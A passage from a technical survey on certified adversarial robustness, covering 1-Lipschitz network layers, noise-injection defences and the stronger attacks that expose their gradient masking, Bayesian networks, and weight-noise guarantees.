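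How much a local constant helps depends on where the slack comes from. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the slack on MNIST, using the largest gradients they could find in place of the true constants. In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants was 39.9 times the estimated global constant, which was only 1.13 times the local one. Nearly all of the avoidable slack therefore came from multiplying the layers' constants, and a local constant would have helped mainly by avoiding that product.

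Training against the bound led the network to learn weights for which the bound is much tighter. After Lipschitz-margin training, the layer product was only 1.42 times the estimated global constant, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, an attack on the ordinary network succeeded with a median change of 0.97.

A nearly exact bound does not remove the restriction that Huster and colleagues identified, because training may have tightened the bound by ruling out functions such as |x|. The large SVHN network lost about two percentage points of clean accuracy, and its median certified radius was only about 0.029. Raising the median above 0.08 required changing the architecture and lowered clean accuracy to 86%.

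## Building networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

A network can be built from layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1 for any parameter values. The whole network's constant is then also at most 1, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, and training only has to widen the margins. Lipschitz-margin training, by contrast, lets the constant vary and tightens the product of the layers' constants only as a by-product.

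### Orthogonal layers

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm gives such a network, but a poor one. In the earlier example, the layers diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) become diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1). With a ReLU between them, they map x to ¼ ReLU(x). The true constant is now ¼ while the bound is 1, so the certificates are still four times too small. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) explains that this happens in deep networks generally, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction. Signals and gradients therefore shrink as they pass through the layers, which can stall training.

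An orthogonal matrix W preserves the length of every vector x, since WᵀW = I gives ‖Wx‖₂² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖₂². A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so for a stack of such layers, the product bound equals the true Lipschitz constant at any depth. A layer that changes the number of coordinates can only be semi-orthogonal. It still preserves every length if it adds coordinates, but it has to discard some directions if it removes them. A classifier turns thousands of pixel values into a few scores, so it has to discard some directions too.

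### Activations that preserve length

The activation functions also have to preserve the gradient's length. ReLU does not, because during backpropagation it sets the gradient to zero at every unit that is off. If half of the gradient's squared length falls on such units in each layer, the gradient is 32 times shorter after ten layers. Unlike an ordinary network, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot compensate with larger weights.

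MinMax splits the units into pairs and replaces each pair (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)). The output contains the same two numbers, possibly swapped, so the signal and the gradient both keep their length. GroupSort does the same by sorting larger groups. The absolute value also preserves length, because it only changes signs.

These functions also remove the simplest restriction that Huster and colleagues found. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute |x| only if its layer product is at least 2. With MinMax, a product of 1 is enough:

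1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2.
2. MinMax sorts the pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. The second layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Cem Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate any single-output Lipschitz function. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that their result holds for the maximum norm and does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm.

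ReLU can also work if the layer has a skip connection. The function x − 2 max(0, x) equals −|x|, so its slope is −1 or +1 and never zero. Davide Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region.

The choice among length-preserving functions matters little. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, showed that rotating a pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back gives exactly MinMax. With the absolute value on three quarters of its channels, their network certified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, compared with 72.7% with MinMax.

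### Computing the weights from free parameters

In most constructions, the optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and a formula converts θ into weights that always give the layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Training evaluates and differentiates this formula at every update. Afterwards, the network can usually store the resulting weights instead of recomputing them.

Convolutions make this harder because their windows overlap, so an orthogonal kernel matrix does not give an orthogonal convolution. Several methods therefore use the Fourier transform. If a convolution wraps around at the edges of an s × s image with c channels, the transform splits it into a separate c × c matrix for each of the s² frequencies. The convolution preserves length if each of these matrices does.

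**Cayley transform.** Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter used this method for convolutions in 2021. It starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and sets

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Transposing W swaps I − A and I + A, and since the factors commute, WᵀW = I. For two coordinates, with a and −a off the diagonal of A, W is a rotation by 2 arctan(a), an angle that can approach a half-turn but never reach it. The transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, as Luo and colleagues note. It also requires inverting a c × c matrix at every frequency, which takes about s²c³ operations per update.

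**Skew-orthogonal convolutions (SOC).** Singla and Feizi, also in 2021, used the matrix exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

which is orthogonal whenever A is skew-symmetric. The method needs no Fourier transform, since it can apply each power of A by repeating a convolution. But it has to repeat those convolutions for every image, even after training, and it has to cut the series off somewhere. In the two-coordinate example, stopping after A²/2 stretches every vector by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4), or 12% when a = 1.

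**Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL).** Prach and Lampert only rescale the columns of θ. They divide column i by the square root of Dᵢ = Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ, the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. To see why this works, let M = θᵀθ and take any vector w. Since 2|wᵢwⱼ| ≤ wᵢ² + wⱼ²,

‖θw‖₂² = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ ≤ Σᵢ Dᵢwᵢ².

Setting wᵢ = vᵢ/√Dᵢ turns the right-hand side into ‖v‖₂², so the rescaled matrix never lengthens v.

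For example, the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) give D = (2, 3). The rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41, so it shrinks one direction by more than half. If the columns were orthogonal, both singular values would be 1. A network with orthogonal columns can therefore produce a wider range of scores and a lower loss, so training moves the weights towards orthogonality without any penalty. The rescaling takes little computation, and for a convolution the amount depends on the size of the kernel, not the image.

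**SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL).** Araujo and colleagues introduced these in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023). They combine the AOL rescaling with a skip connection:

f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b),

where D is the diagonal matrix of the Dᵢ. Suppose the input changes by u, so that the inputs to the ReLUs change by d = θᵀu and their outputs by e. Expanding the square and applying the AOL inequality to the last term gives

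‖u − 2θD⁻¹e‖₂² ≤ ‖u‖₂² − 4 Σᵢ eᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ)/Dᵢ.

For a ReLU, eᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ) is never negative (LipSDP uses the same fact), so the output changes by no more than the input. Each layer has to apply θ twice, once transposed.

**Block reflectors (BRO).** Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, used

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

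where V has m rows and n columns, with n < m. The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects onto the space spanned by V's columns, so P² = P and W² = I − 4P + 4P = I. Since W is also symmetric, it is orthogonal. It reverses the n directions in that space and leaves the others unchanged. If V were square, W would always be −I and could learn nothing. The formula is exact and only inverts an n × n matrix, but for convolutions it has to do so at every frequency.

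A single reflector can't represent every orthogonal matrix, but deep networks of reflectors did about as well as those built from SOC or from LOT, an orthogonal layer that uses Newton's method to find a matrix square root. In a ten-layer network on CIFAR-100 with an initial width of 32 channels, BRO trained in 10% less time than SOC and a third of the time LOT took. At a width of 64, BRO took 21% longer to train than SOC, but SOC took almost eight times as long to make predictions.

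### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

LipNeXt has no formula of this kind. It stores the orthogonal matrix W itself and changes it only in ways that keep it orthogonal:

1. Compute the gradient with respect to W and remove the part that would take W away from the set of orthogonal matrices.
2. Use the remainder and the learning rate to form a small skew-symmetric matrix A.
3. Replace W by W exp(A), which is a product of two orthogonal matrices.
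4. At the end of each epoch, replace W by the nearest orthogonal matrix, to remove accumulated errors.

SOC computes the exponential of a whole parameter matrix, whereas LipNeXt computes the exponential of a single update. Large networks use learning rates of around 0.001, so A is usually tiny and a few terms of the series are enough. In the two-coordinate example with a = 0.03, stopping after A²/2 stretches a vector by one part in ten million. An update therefore takes at most five extra matrix multiplications.

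Nobody seems to know how to make such updates directly on a convolution kernel, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It mixes the channels at each pixel with orthogonal matrices, and between these steps it shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution acting on each channel separately and wrapping around the edges preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem holds for small kernels, but not for kernels as wide as the image. For example, on a ring of four pixels, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves length.

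LipNeXt runs well in 16-bit arithmetic, while BRO's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, which current software handles less efficiently. Lai and colleagues built a network called BRONet from BRO layers. On eight H100 GPUs, one pass through ImageNet took 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million parameters and 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table shows published results on CIFAR-10 without extra training data. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii.

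| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, width 1,024 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
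| LipNeXt, width 2,048 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

These radii are small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by only 0.65 on the 0–255 scale.

The networks differ in much more than their layers. Lai and colleagues made a fairer comparison by swapping different layers into one architecture, with the same loss and the same extra data. Certified accuracy at 36/255 then ranged only from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO, with clean accuracies of 85.7% and 87.2%. LOT was at a disadvantage because memory limits allowed only two LOT layers instead of twelve. Layers that were not orthogonal by construction, but had a penalty on their Lipschitz constant, reached 78.1% with a clean accuracy of 86.7%. The choice of layer therefore explains little of the nine-point gap between Cayley and BRONet in the table.

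### The margin and temperature in the loss

Prach and Lampert train with a cross-entropy that subtracts an adjustable offset from the correct class's score, as Lipschitz-margin training in effect does, and then divides all the scores by an adjustable temperature t. Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing the scores by t has the same effect as training with a Lipschitz constant of 1/t. Their results for L = 1, 4 and 16, given in the previous section, therefore also show the effect of lowering t from 1 to 1/4 and then to 1/16. Clean accuracy rose at each step, but certified accuracy was highest at t = 1/4.

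With two classes and no offset, an image with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.31 at t = 1 but 0.018 at t = 1/4. Training at the lower temperature therefore concentrates on images that are misclassified or close to the boundary. Training at a higher temperature keeps widening margins that are already large, which helps at large radii but usually lowers clean accuracy.

The AOL network in the table shows this trade-off. It certifies 49.0% of images at 108/255, compared with 43.3% for the larger LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower and it certifies 9.2 points fewer images at 36/255. SLL shows a similar pattern. But when Lai and colleagues trained SLL layers with the same loss as the others, SLL was 1.2 points behind BRO at 108/255, so its advantage at large radii probably came from the training settings rather than the layer. That comparison did not include AOL.

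Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss computes the cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature, then multiplies it by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the resulting probability of the correct class. This factor falls from about 0.03 at p = 0.5 to 0.00001 at p = 0.9, so images that already have adequate margins hardly affect training. On ImageNet, the loss raised the certified accuracy of an earlier network, LiResNet, from 35.3% to 36.6% at 36/255, and its clean accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8%. A different pooling layer added 0.5 points of certified accuracy, and BRO layers added another 0.5.

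### Width and generated data

*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) notes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it. If so, larger networks should help, and they do on ImageNet. The next table shows results for a separately trained version of each network at each radius, except for BRONet, which has results only for the smaller radius.

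| Network | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Clean | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, which papers on randomised smoothing usually report, LipNeXt leads by 8.2 points over a network about forty times smaller. At radius 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with two million generated images. LipNeXt was trained without generated images, so the comparison does not separate the effects of design, size and data.

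Hu and colleagues tested the effect of network size more directly on 400 of the ImageNet classes. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Adding layers helped less, since going from 32 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8% and clean accuracy from 45.8% to 47.5%.

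On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, widening a network can reduce certified accuracy. Doubling LipNeXt's width raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues report that certified accuracy fell as they enlarged the network further, which they attribute to overfitting on the small dataset.

Training with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, reduces this problem. Four million of these images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 from 69.8% to 78.1% and its clean accuracy from 81.0% to 87.0%, a much larger gain than any change of layer gave. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, also trained with generated data, reached 81.7% certified and 92.7% clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy is close to the 92.95% of an ordinary ResNet-18 that Chiron and colleagues trained without extra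 data.

The gains from more data probably won't continue at the same rate. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a later measurement by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, LiResNet would have gained about 30 points when its training set grew about 80-fold, or a little over six doublings, but it gained only 8.3.

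LipNeXt still appears to have the best certified results among 1-Lipschitz classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking*, published in October 2026, describes no newer classification architecture and reports no known transformer with certificates at comparable radii.

### Approximation and rounding errors

A certificate is valid only if the network, as it runs, has the Lipschitz constant that the calculation assumes. SOC truncates a series, so its constant can slightly exceed 1. Lai and colleagues found that LOT could produce matrices far from orthogonal from ordinary random starting values, even after 50 Newton steps. Even exact formulas are subject to rounding when computed, and *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that LipNeXt's use of low precision makes its certificates depend on rounding throughout the pipeline.

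Coding errors can matter more. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. They wrote a replacement certifier and proved it correct in Dafny, a language for writing verified programs. *Orthogonium* (2026), a library that provides many of these layers through one interface, includes unit tests for all of them.

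Attacks are only a weak check on certified accuracy. Lai and colleagues used AutoAttack on a medium-sized BRONet with 81.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the network classified 76.1% of images correctly at 36/255, where 69.9% had certificates, and 62.6% at 108/255, where 40.4% had them. These results are consistent with the certificates, but the gaps of 6 and 22 points mean that a moderately inflated certified accuracy would also have passed.

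## Adding noise to weights and activations

The networks described so far are deterministic, so the same image always gets the same scores. Noise makes the scores random. It can go into the input, the activations (the values that one layer passes to the next) or the weights, and the choice affects what one can prove about the network.

The best-known papers on noise injection add noise to the input or to activations, not to the weights. Hadi Salman and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues add it to the input, while Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues and Rafael Pinot and colleagues add it to either. Their certificates depend on where the noise is added. Adding noise to the weights is a separate practice and comes with no certificate of this kind.

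How often a linear classifier is correct under weight noise does not determine its distance to the decision boundary. Take the earlier weights (3, 4) and input (1, 1), which give a score of 7, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 to each weight. The score then has a standard deviation of 2√2 and stays positive in 99.3% of draws. Weights of (103, −96) give the same score and the same 99.3%, because at a fixed noise level the score's standard deviation depends only on the length of the input. The distance to the boundary, however, is 1.4 for the first classifier and 0.05 for the second. If the same noise is added to the input instead, it is multiplied by the weights, and the share of correct draws is 75.8% for the first classifier and 51.0% for the second. Calculating a distance from the share of correct draws under weight noise also requires a bound on the weights, such as a Lipschitz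 constant.

### Parametric noise injection

*Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) introduces PNI, a method that learns the amount of noise during training. When the noise is added to the weights, PNI works as follows.

1. For each layer, compute the standard deviation s of its weights.
2. Draw a Gaussian number with standard deviation s for every weight, multiply it by the layer's noise scale α, and add it to the weight. Each layer has a single α, which starts at 0.25.
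3. Run seven-step PGD against the noisy network, with a budget of 8/255.
4. Average the loss on the clean images and the loss on the altered images.
5. Update the weights and the noise scales by backpropagation. The derivative with respect to α is the sum, over the layer's weights, of each noise value times the derivative of the loss with respect to the noisy weight.

The network also draws fresh noise when it makes predictions, so it can give the same image different labels on different runs.

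The table shows results for a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Noise scales | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with PNI | 0.001–0.009 | 92.11% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PNI, noise off during the attack | at most 0.006, except for one layer at 5.856 | 71.00% | 18.11% |
| Adversarial training with PNI, noise on throughout | 0.049–0.771 in the first five layers, at most 0.033 in the others | 84.89% | 45.94% |
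| Adversarial training without PNI | none | 83.84% | 39.14% |

Under ordinary training, the noise almost vanished and the network had no robustness. A second-order Taylor expansion in the weights explains this. Noise raises the average loss by about ½α²s²T, where T is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each of the layer's weights. Near a minimum of the loss, T cannot be negative, so gradient descent lowers the loss by shrinking α. PNI therefore needs adversarial training to keep its noise, so it does not avoid the minimax problem.

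Rakin and colleagues describe the choice of α as a trade-off in which more noise strengthens the defence but lowers clean accuracy. The second row of the table suggests a less favourable explanation, that training keeps the noise large because it interferes with the attack. When PGD attacked the network without its noise, the noise scales shrank sharply in every layer but one. Several layers kept large scales only when the noise was also present during the attack.

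Results with the noise switched off at prediction time support this explanation. Accuracy under PGD fell to 31.45%, well below the 39.14% of adversarial training without PNI. If training with noise had made the weights more robust, they should have done at least as well as weights from ordinary adversarial training. Of the seven network sizes tested, this happened only with the 56-layer one.

Rakin and colleagues argued that the gain was not due to gradient masking, which papers on noise usually call gradient obfuscation. They used a checklist of five warning signs from a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner:

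- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks with access.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

PNI showed none of these signs, and it stayed ahead of plain adversarial training when PGD was increased to 100 steps. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave weaker support. On a ResNet-20 with four times the width, the attack needed changes with an average Euclidean length of 1.97 to cause an error, with or without PNI. On the larger ResNet-18, PNI raised the average from 2.39 to 2.63.

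### Other ways to choose the noise

Several other defences change where the noise goes or how training sets it.

- **Random Self-Ensemble** (Liu and colleagues, 2018) adds Gaussian noise in front of the convolutional layers, at a level that its designers set by hand. It averages several noisy runs for each prediction and does not use adversarial training.
- **Adv-BNN** (Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the weights a probability distribution, as in a Bayesian neural network, and trains that distribution adversarially.
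- **Learn2Perturb** (Jeddi and colleagues, 2020) extends PNI by learning many noise strengths per layer instead of one. Training alternates between updating the noise and updating the weights, and uses adversarial examples.
- **SE-SNN** (Yu and colleagues, 2021) adds noise only to the activations before the final layer. An extra term in the loss rewards noise with high entropy, which stops it from shrinking, so the method can train on clean images alone.

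*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2021) also adds noise only before the final layer and trains on clean images. The noise is correlated across activations, with a covariance matrix Σ that is learned during training. The method adds no noise to the weights, despite its name.

They derive the method, WCA, from a bound for two classes. Suppose that the score without noise is s for an image of class +1, and that the final layer has weights w. The noise then adds a Gaussian term with standard deviation τ = √(wᵀΣw), and the probability of an error is Φ(−s/τ). The slope of the normal distribution function Φ is never more than 1/√(2π). If an attack can change s by at most Δ, it can therefore raise the probability of an error by at most

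Δ / (τ√(2π)).

Making τ larger shrinks this bound, so WCA adds a term to the loss that rewards a large wᵀΣw for every class. A penalty on large weights and covariances keeps both from growing without limit.

However, the bound covers only the increase in errors. Suppose s = 2 and an attack can lower it by 3. The attack raises the probability of an error from 2.3% to 84.1% with τ = 1, and from 42.1% to 54.0% with τ = 10. The increase is much smaller with τ = 10, mainly because the classifier already makes many errors on the clean image. If an attack changes the sign of the noise-free score, the noisy two-class classifier is wrong more than half of the time at any noise level.

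Even so, WCA's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 was well above that of three other noise-injection methods. It reached 71.4% under ten-step PGD and 93.2% on clean images, compared with 56.1% and 85.3% for Learn2Perturb, 53.6% and 82.2% for Adv-BNN, and 49.4% and 87.2% for PNI. Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged 50 gradients at each attack step to reduce the effect of the noise, and concluded that WCA passed the same checklist.

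Their own results gave reason for doubt. Under PGD with 100 random restarts, accuracy was 73.2% at a budget of 1/255 and still 71.2% at 8/255. The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 49.0% at 8/255. The attack without gradients therefore did much better than the one with them, which is the second warning sign on the list. They had checked for this sign with a different attack, which changes only a few pixels. On the undefended network, PGD was the stronger attack, as is normal, and accuracy was 0% under PGD and 6.0% under the Square Attack.

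### Stronger attacks on noisy networks

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) used PNI to test the checklist itself in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and adversarially fine-tuned DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on all 1,000, each with and without PNI. They attacked each network using ten-step PGD with five restarts, then repeated the attack on the PNI networks with gradients averaged over 25 noise draws for the ResNet and five for the transformer.

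| Network and budget | Without PNI | With PNI, ordinary PGD | With PNI, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

PNI seemed to help under ordinary PGD, but when PGD used averaged gradients, the noisy networks did worse than the same architectures without noise. The result was the same when Popovic and colleagues gave each channel or each weight its own noise scale, and when they put the noise in the ResNet's activations. PNI did raise clean accuracy, from 78.12% to 82.02% for the ResNet at 4/255. Adversarial training with a smaller budget also tends to give higher clean accuracy and lower robustness, so the noise may have weakened the training attack.

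The study used new networks on other data, so it does not measure how robust the original CIFAR-10 networks were, but it shows that passing the checklist cannot rule out gradient masking. Popovic and colleagues point out that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had warned that their list might miss some cases.

In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) later attacked their own defence along with PNI, Learn2Perturb and SE-SNN. They found that averaging over the network's noise still left a rugged loss surface, on which the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Their attack therefore computes gradients at 16 randomly shifted copies of the current image, with 16 noise draws for each copy, and follows the average of all 256. They retrained the defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and attacked them with a budget of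 8/255. The first four columns of results are for ten-step attacks.

| Defence | Ordinary PGD | Noise averaged | Images shifted | Both | Both, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 50.6% | 49.1% | 48.7% | 34.8% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 58.9% | 54.4% | 55.0% | 47.2% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 46.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 72.0% | 58.4% | 61.1% | 53.3% | 37.6% |

For PNI, each kind of averaging had little effect alone, but the two together lowered accuracy by almost 16 points. Part of that drop may come from using 256 gradients per step instead of 16. Eustratiadis and colleagues tried up to 32 samples of either kind alone, which lowered accuracy less than the combination did, but they did not try 256.

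The number of steps also mattered. Without shifted images, 100 steps of PGD lowered Learn2Perturb's accuracy to 20.5% and SE-SNN's to 13.9%. Smoothing the loss with shifted images lowered these figures by only another one or two points, but it lowered PNI from 31.4% to 13.7% and WCA from 58.6% to 37.6%. The comparison shows that the earlier figures were far too high, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining robustness is due to the noise, because it doesn't include a network with plain adversarial training.

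### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network also has random weights, but it draws them from a posterior distribution. Training obtains this posterior by updating a prior distribution to give more probability to weights that fit the data well. To classify an image, the network averages the class probabilities from several draws of the weights. The posterior of a neural network cannot be computed exactly, so it has to be approximated. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest, by simulating a long sequence of weight samples, but it is practical only for small networks. Variational inference is faster and fits a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian.

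Some researchers expected these networks to be robust without adversarial training. Ginevra Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that, with unlimited data and under idealised conditions, the input gradients of the sampled networks average to zero. Experiments on MNIST seemed to confirm the robustness, with accuracies above 90% under attack.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that the attacks in the published code did not work properly. The networks already returned probabilities, but the attack code applied the softmax to them again. With ten classes, the second softmax keeps the probability of the correct class between 1/(e + 9) = 0.085 and e/(e + 9) = 0.23. The cross-entropy then always lies between 1.46 and 2.46, so the attack works with only a compressed version of the loss. Very large class scores also caused numerical overflow, which turned many gradients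 into zeros. Finally, the code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of attacking their average prediction.

After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments with 40-step PGD. Accuracy fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.19% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference. These experiments no longer support the theory for unlimited data, though Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory itself.

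They also trained networks of their own with four inference methods. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, three kinds of Bayesian ResNet-18 had accuracies between 4.2% and 5.3%, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary ResNet-18. On MNIST, a small network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had 0.57% accuracy, and its deterministic counterpart had 1.10%. None of these networks was trained adversarially, so the results do not establish how well Adv-BNN works.

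A Bayesian network could reject adversarial examples if it were uncertain about them, but Feng and colleagues found that Bayesian networks on CIFAR-10 were more uncertain about clean images than about attacked ones. They tested the networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain images first, and averaged the accuracy over all rejection rates. The networks scored between 19% and 23%, whereas random rejection would give about 50%. The standard PGD attack was enough to cause this, even though it was optimized only to produce a wrong label, not to lower uncertainty.

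### Guarantees about changes in the weights

Weight noise does give a guarantee, but mainly against changes in the weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, apply the mathematics of randomised smoothing to a model's parameters. Let p be the model's average score on some test, between 0 and 1, when its weights carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If further training moves the weights by a Euclidean distance r, the average score of the noisy model is still at least

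Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This holds for any direction of movement, including one that an attacker chooses. In their example, the language model Qwen2.5-7B scores at least 0.9 on a test of refusing harmful requests under weight noise with σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score stays above one half as long as the weights move by less than 0.003 × 1.28 ≈ 0.0038. A typical noise draw has a length of about 250, because it changes some seven billion weights at once. The guarantee against chosen changes therefore covers a distance roughly 65,000 times smaller than the random changes the model tolerates.

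Chen and colleagues also connect tolerance of weight changes to tolerance of input changes. If the first layer computes Wx, changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the result, and a suitable change to W would add the same amount. A model that tolerates every small change to W therefore tolerates some changes to its input. They call this analysis heuristic because it considers only the first layer. In their examples, it covers few substitutions other than swaps between tokens with nearly identical representations, such as the same word with and without a leading space.

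### Bounds on new data

Random weights also appear in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a classifier does on new data than on its training data. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, build on a bound by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, a random change to the weights moves every class score by less than γ/4 at every input. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, the error on new data is then at most

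(share of training examples with a margin of at most γ) + 4√( (KL + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from a prior that does not depend on the data. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the prior is centred at zero, KL = ‖w‖₂²/(2σ²). A network that tolerates more noise can use a larger σ, which gives a smaller bound.

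For realistic networks, this form of the bound is far too large. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the second term is below 1 only if KL is below about 3,110. To meet that limit in ResNet-20, which has 270,000 parameters, the noise would have to be about 6.6 times as large as a typical weight and still leave the scores almost unchanged. The largest noise scale learned with PNI in ResNet-20 was 0.77 times the standard deviation of the layer's weights.

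Jiancong Xiao and colleagues extended the theory to robust risk. Their bound has a similar form, but its first term is the share of training examples for which some change within the perturbation budget brings the margin down to γ or less. Making that term small still requires solving the worst-case problem on the training data. Jin and colleagues allow the random changes to different weights to be correlated. Because their theory favours weak correlations, they add a penalty on estimated correlations to adversarial training. The random weights appear only in the theory, and the resulting classifier is deterministic.

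### Certificates for Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network can have a certificate against changes to its input, but the certificate does not come from the noise. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines two properties to certify. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for every input in a region. Decision robustness means that the label from the averaged prediction is safe throughout the region. The paper computes a lower bound on probabilistic robustness.

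1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Form a box around it by allowing each weight to vary within a small interval.
3. Pass the intervals for the inputs and weights through the network, layer by layer, to find an interval that must contain each output. For example, a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and an activation between 1.8 and 2.2 have a product between 1.62 and 2.42.
4. If every possible output is safe, add the posterior probability of the box to the total.
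5. Repeat with new draws, taking care not to count overlapping boxes twice.

For decision robustness, they compute a lower bound on the correct class's average probability. They multiply its lowest probability in each box by the box's posterior probability and add up the results. Weights outside the boxes count as giving the correct class a probability of zero. If the boxes hold 95% of the posterior and the correct class's probability never falls below 0.8 inside them, its average probability is at least 0.76, which certifies the label.

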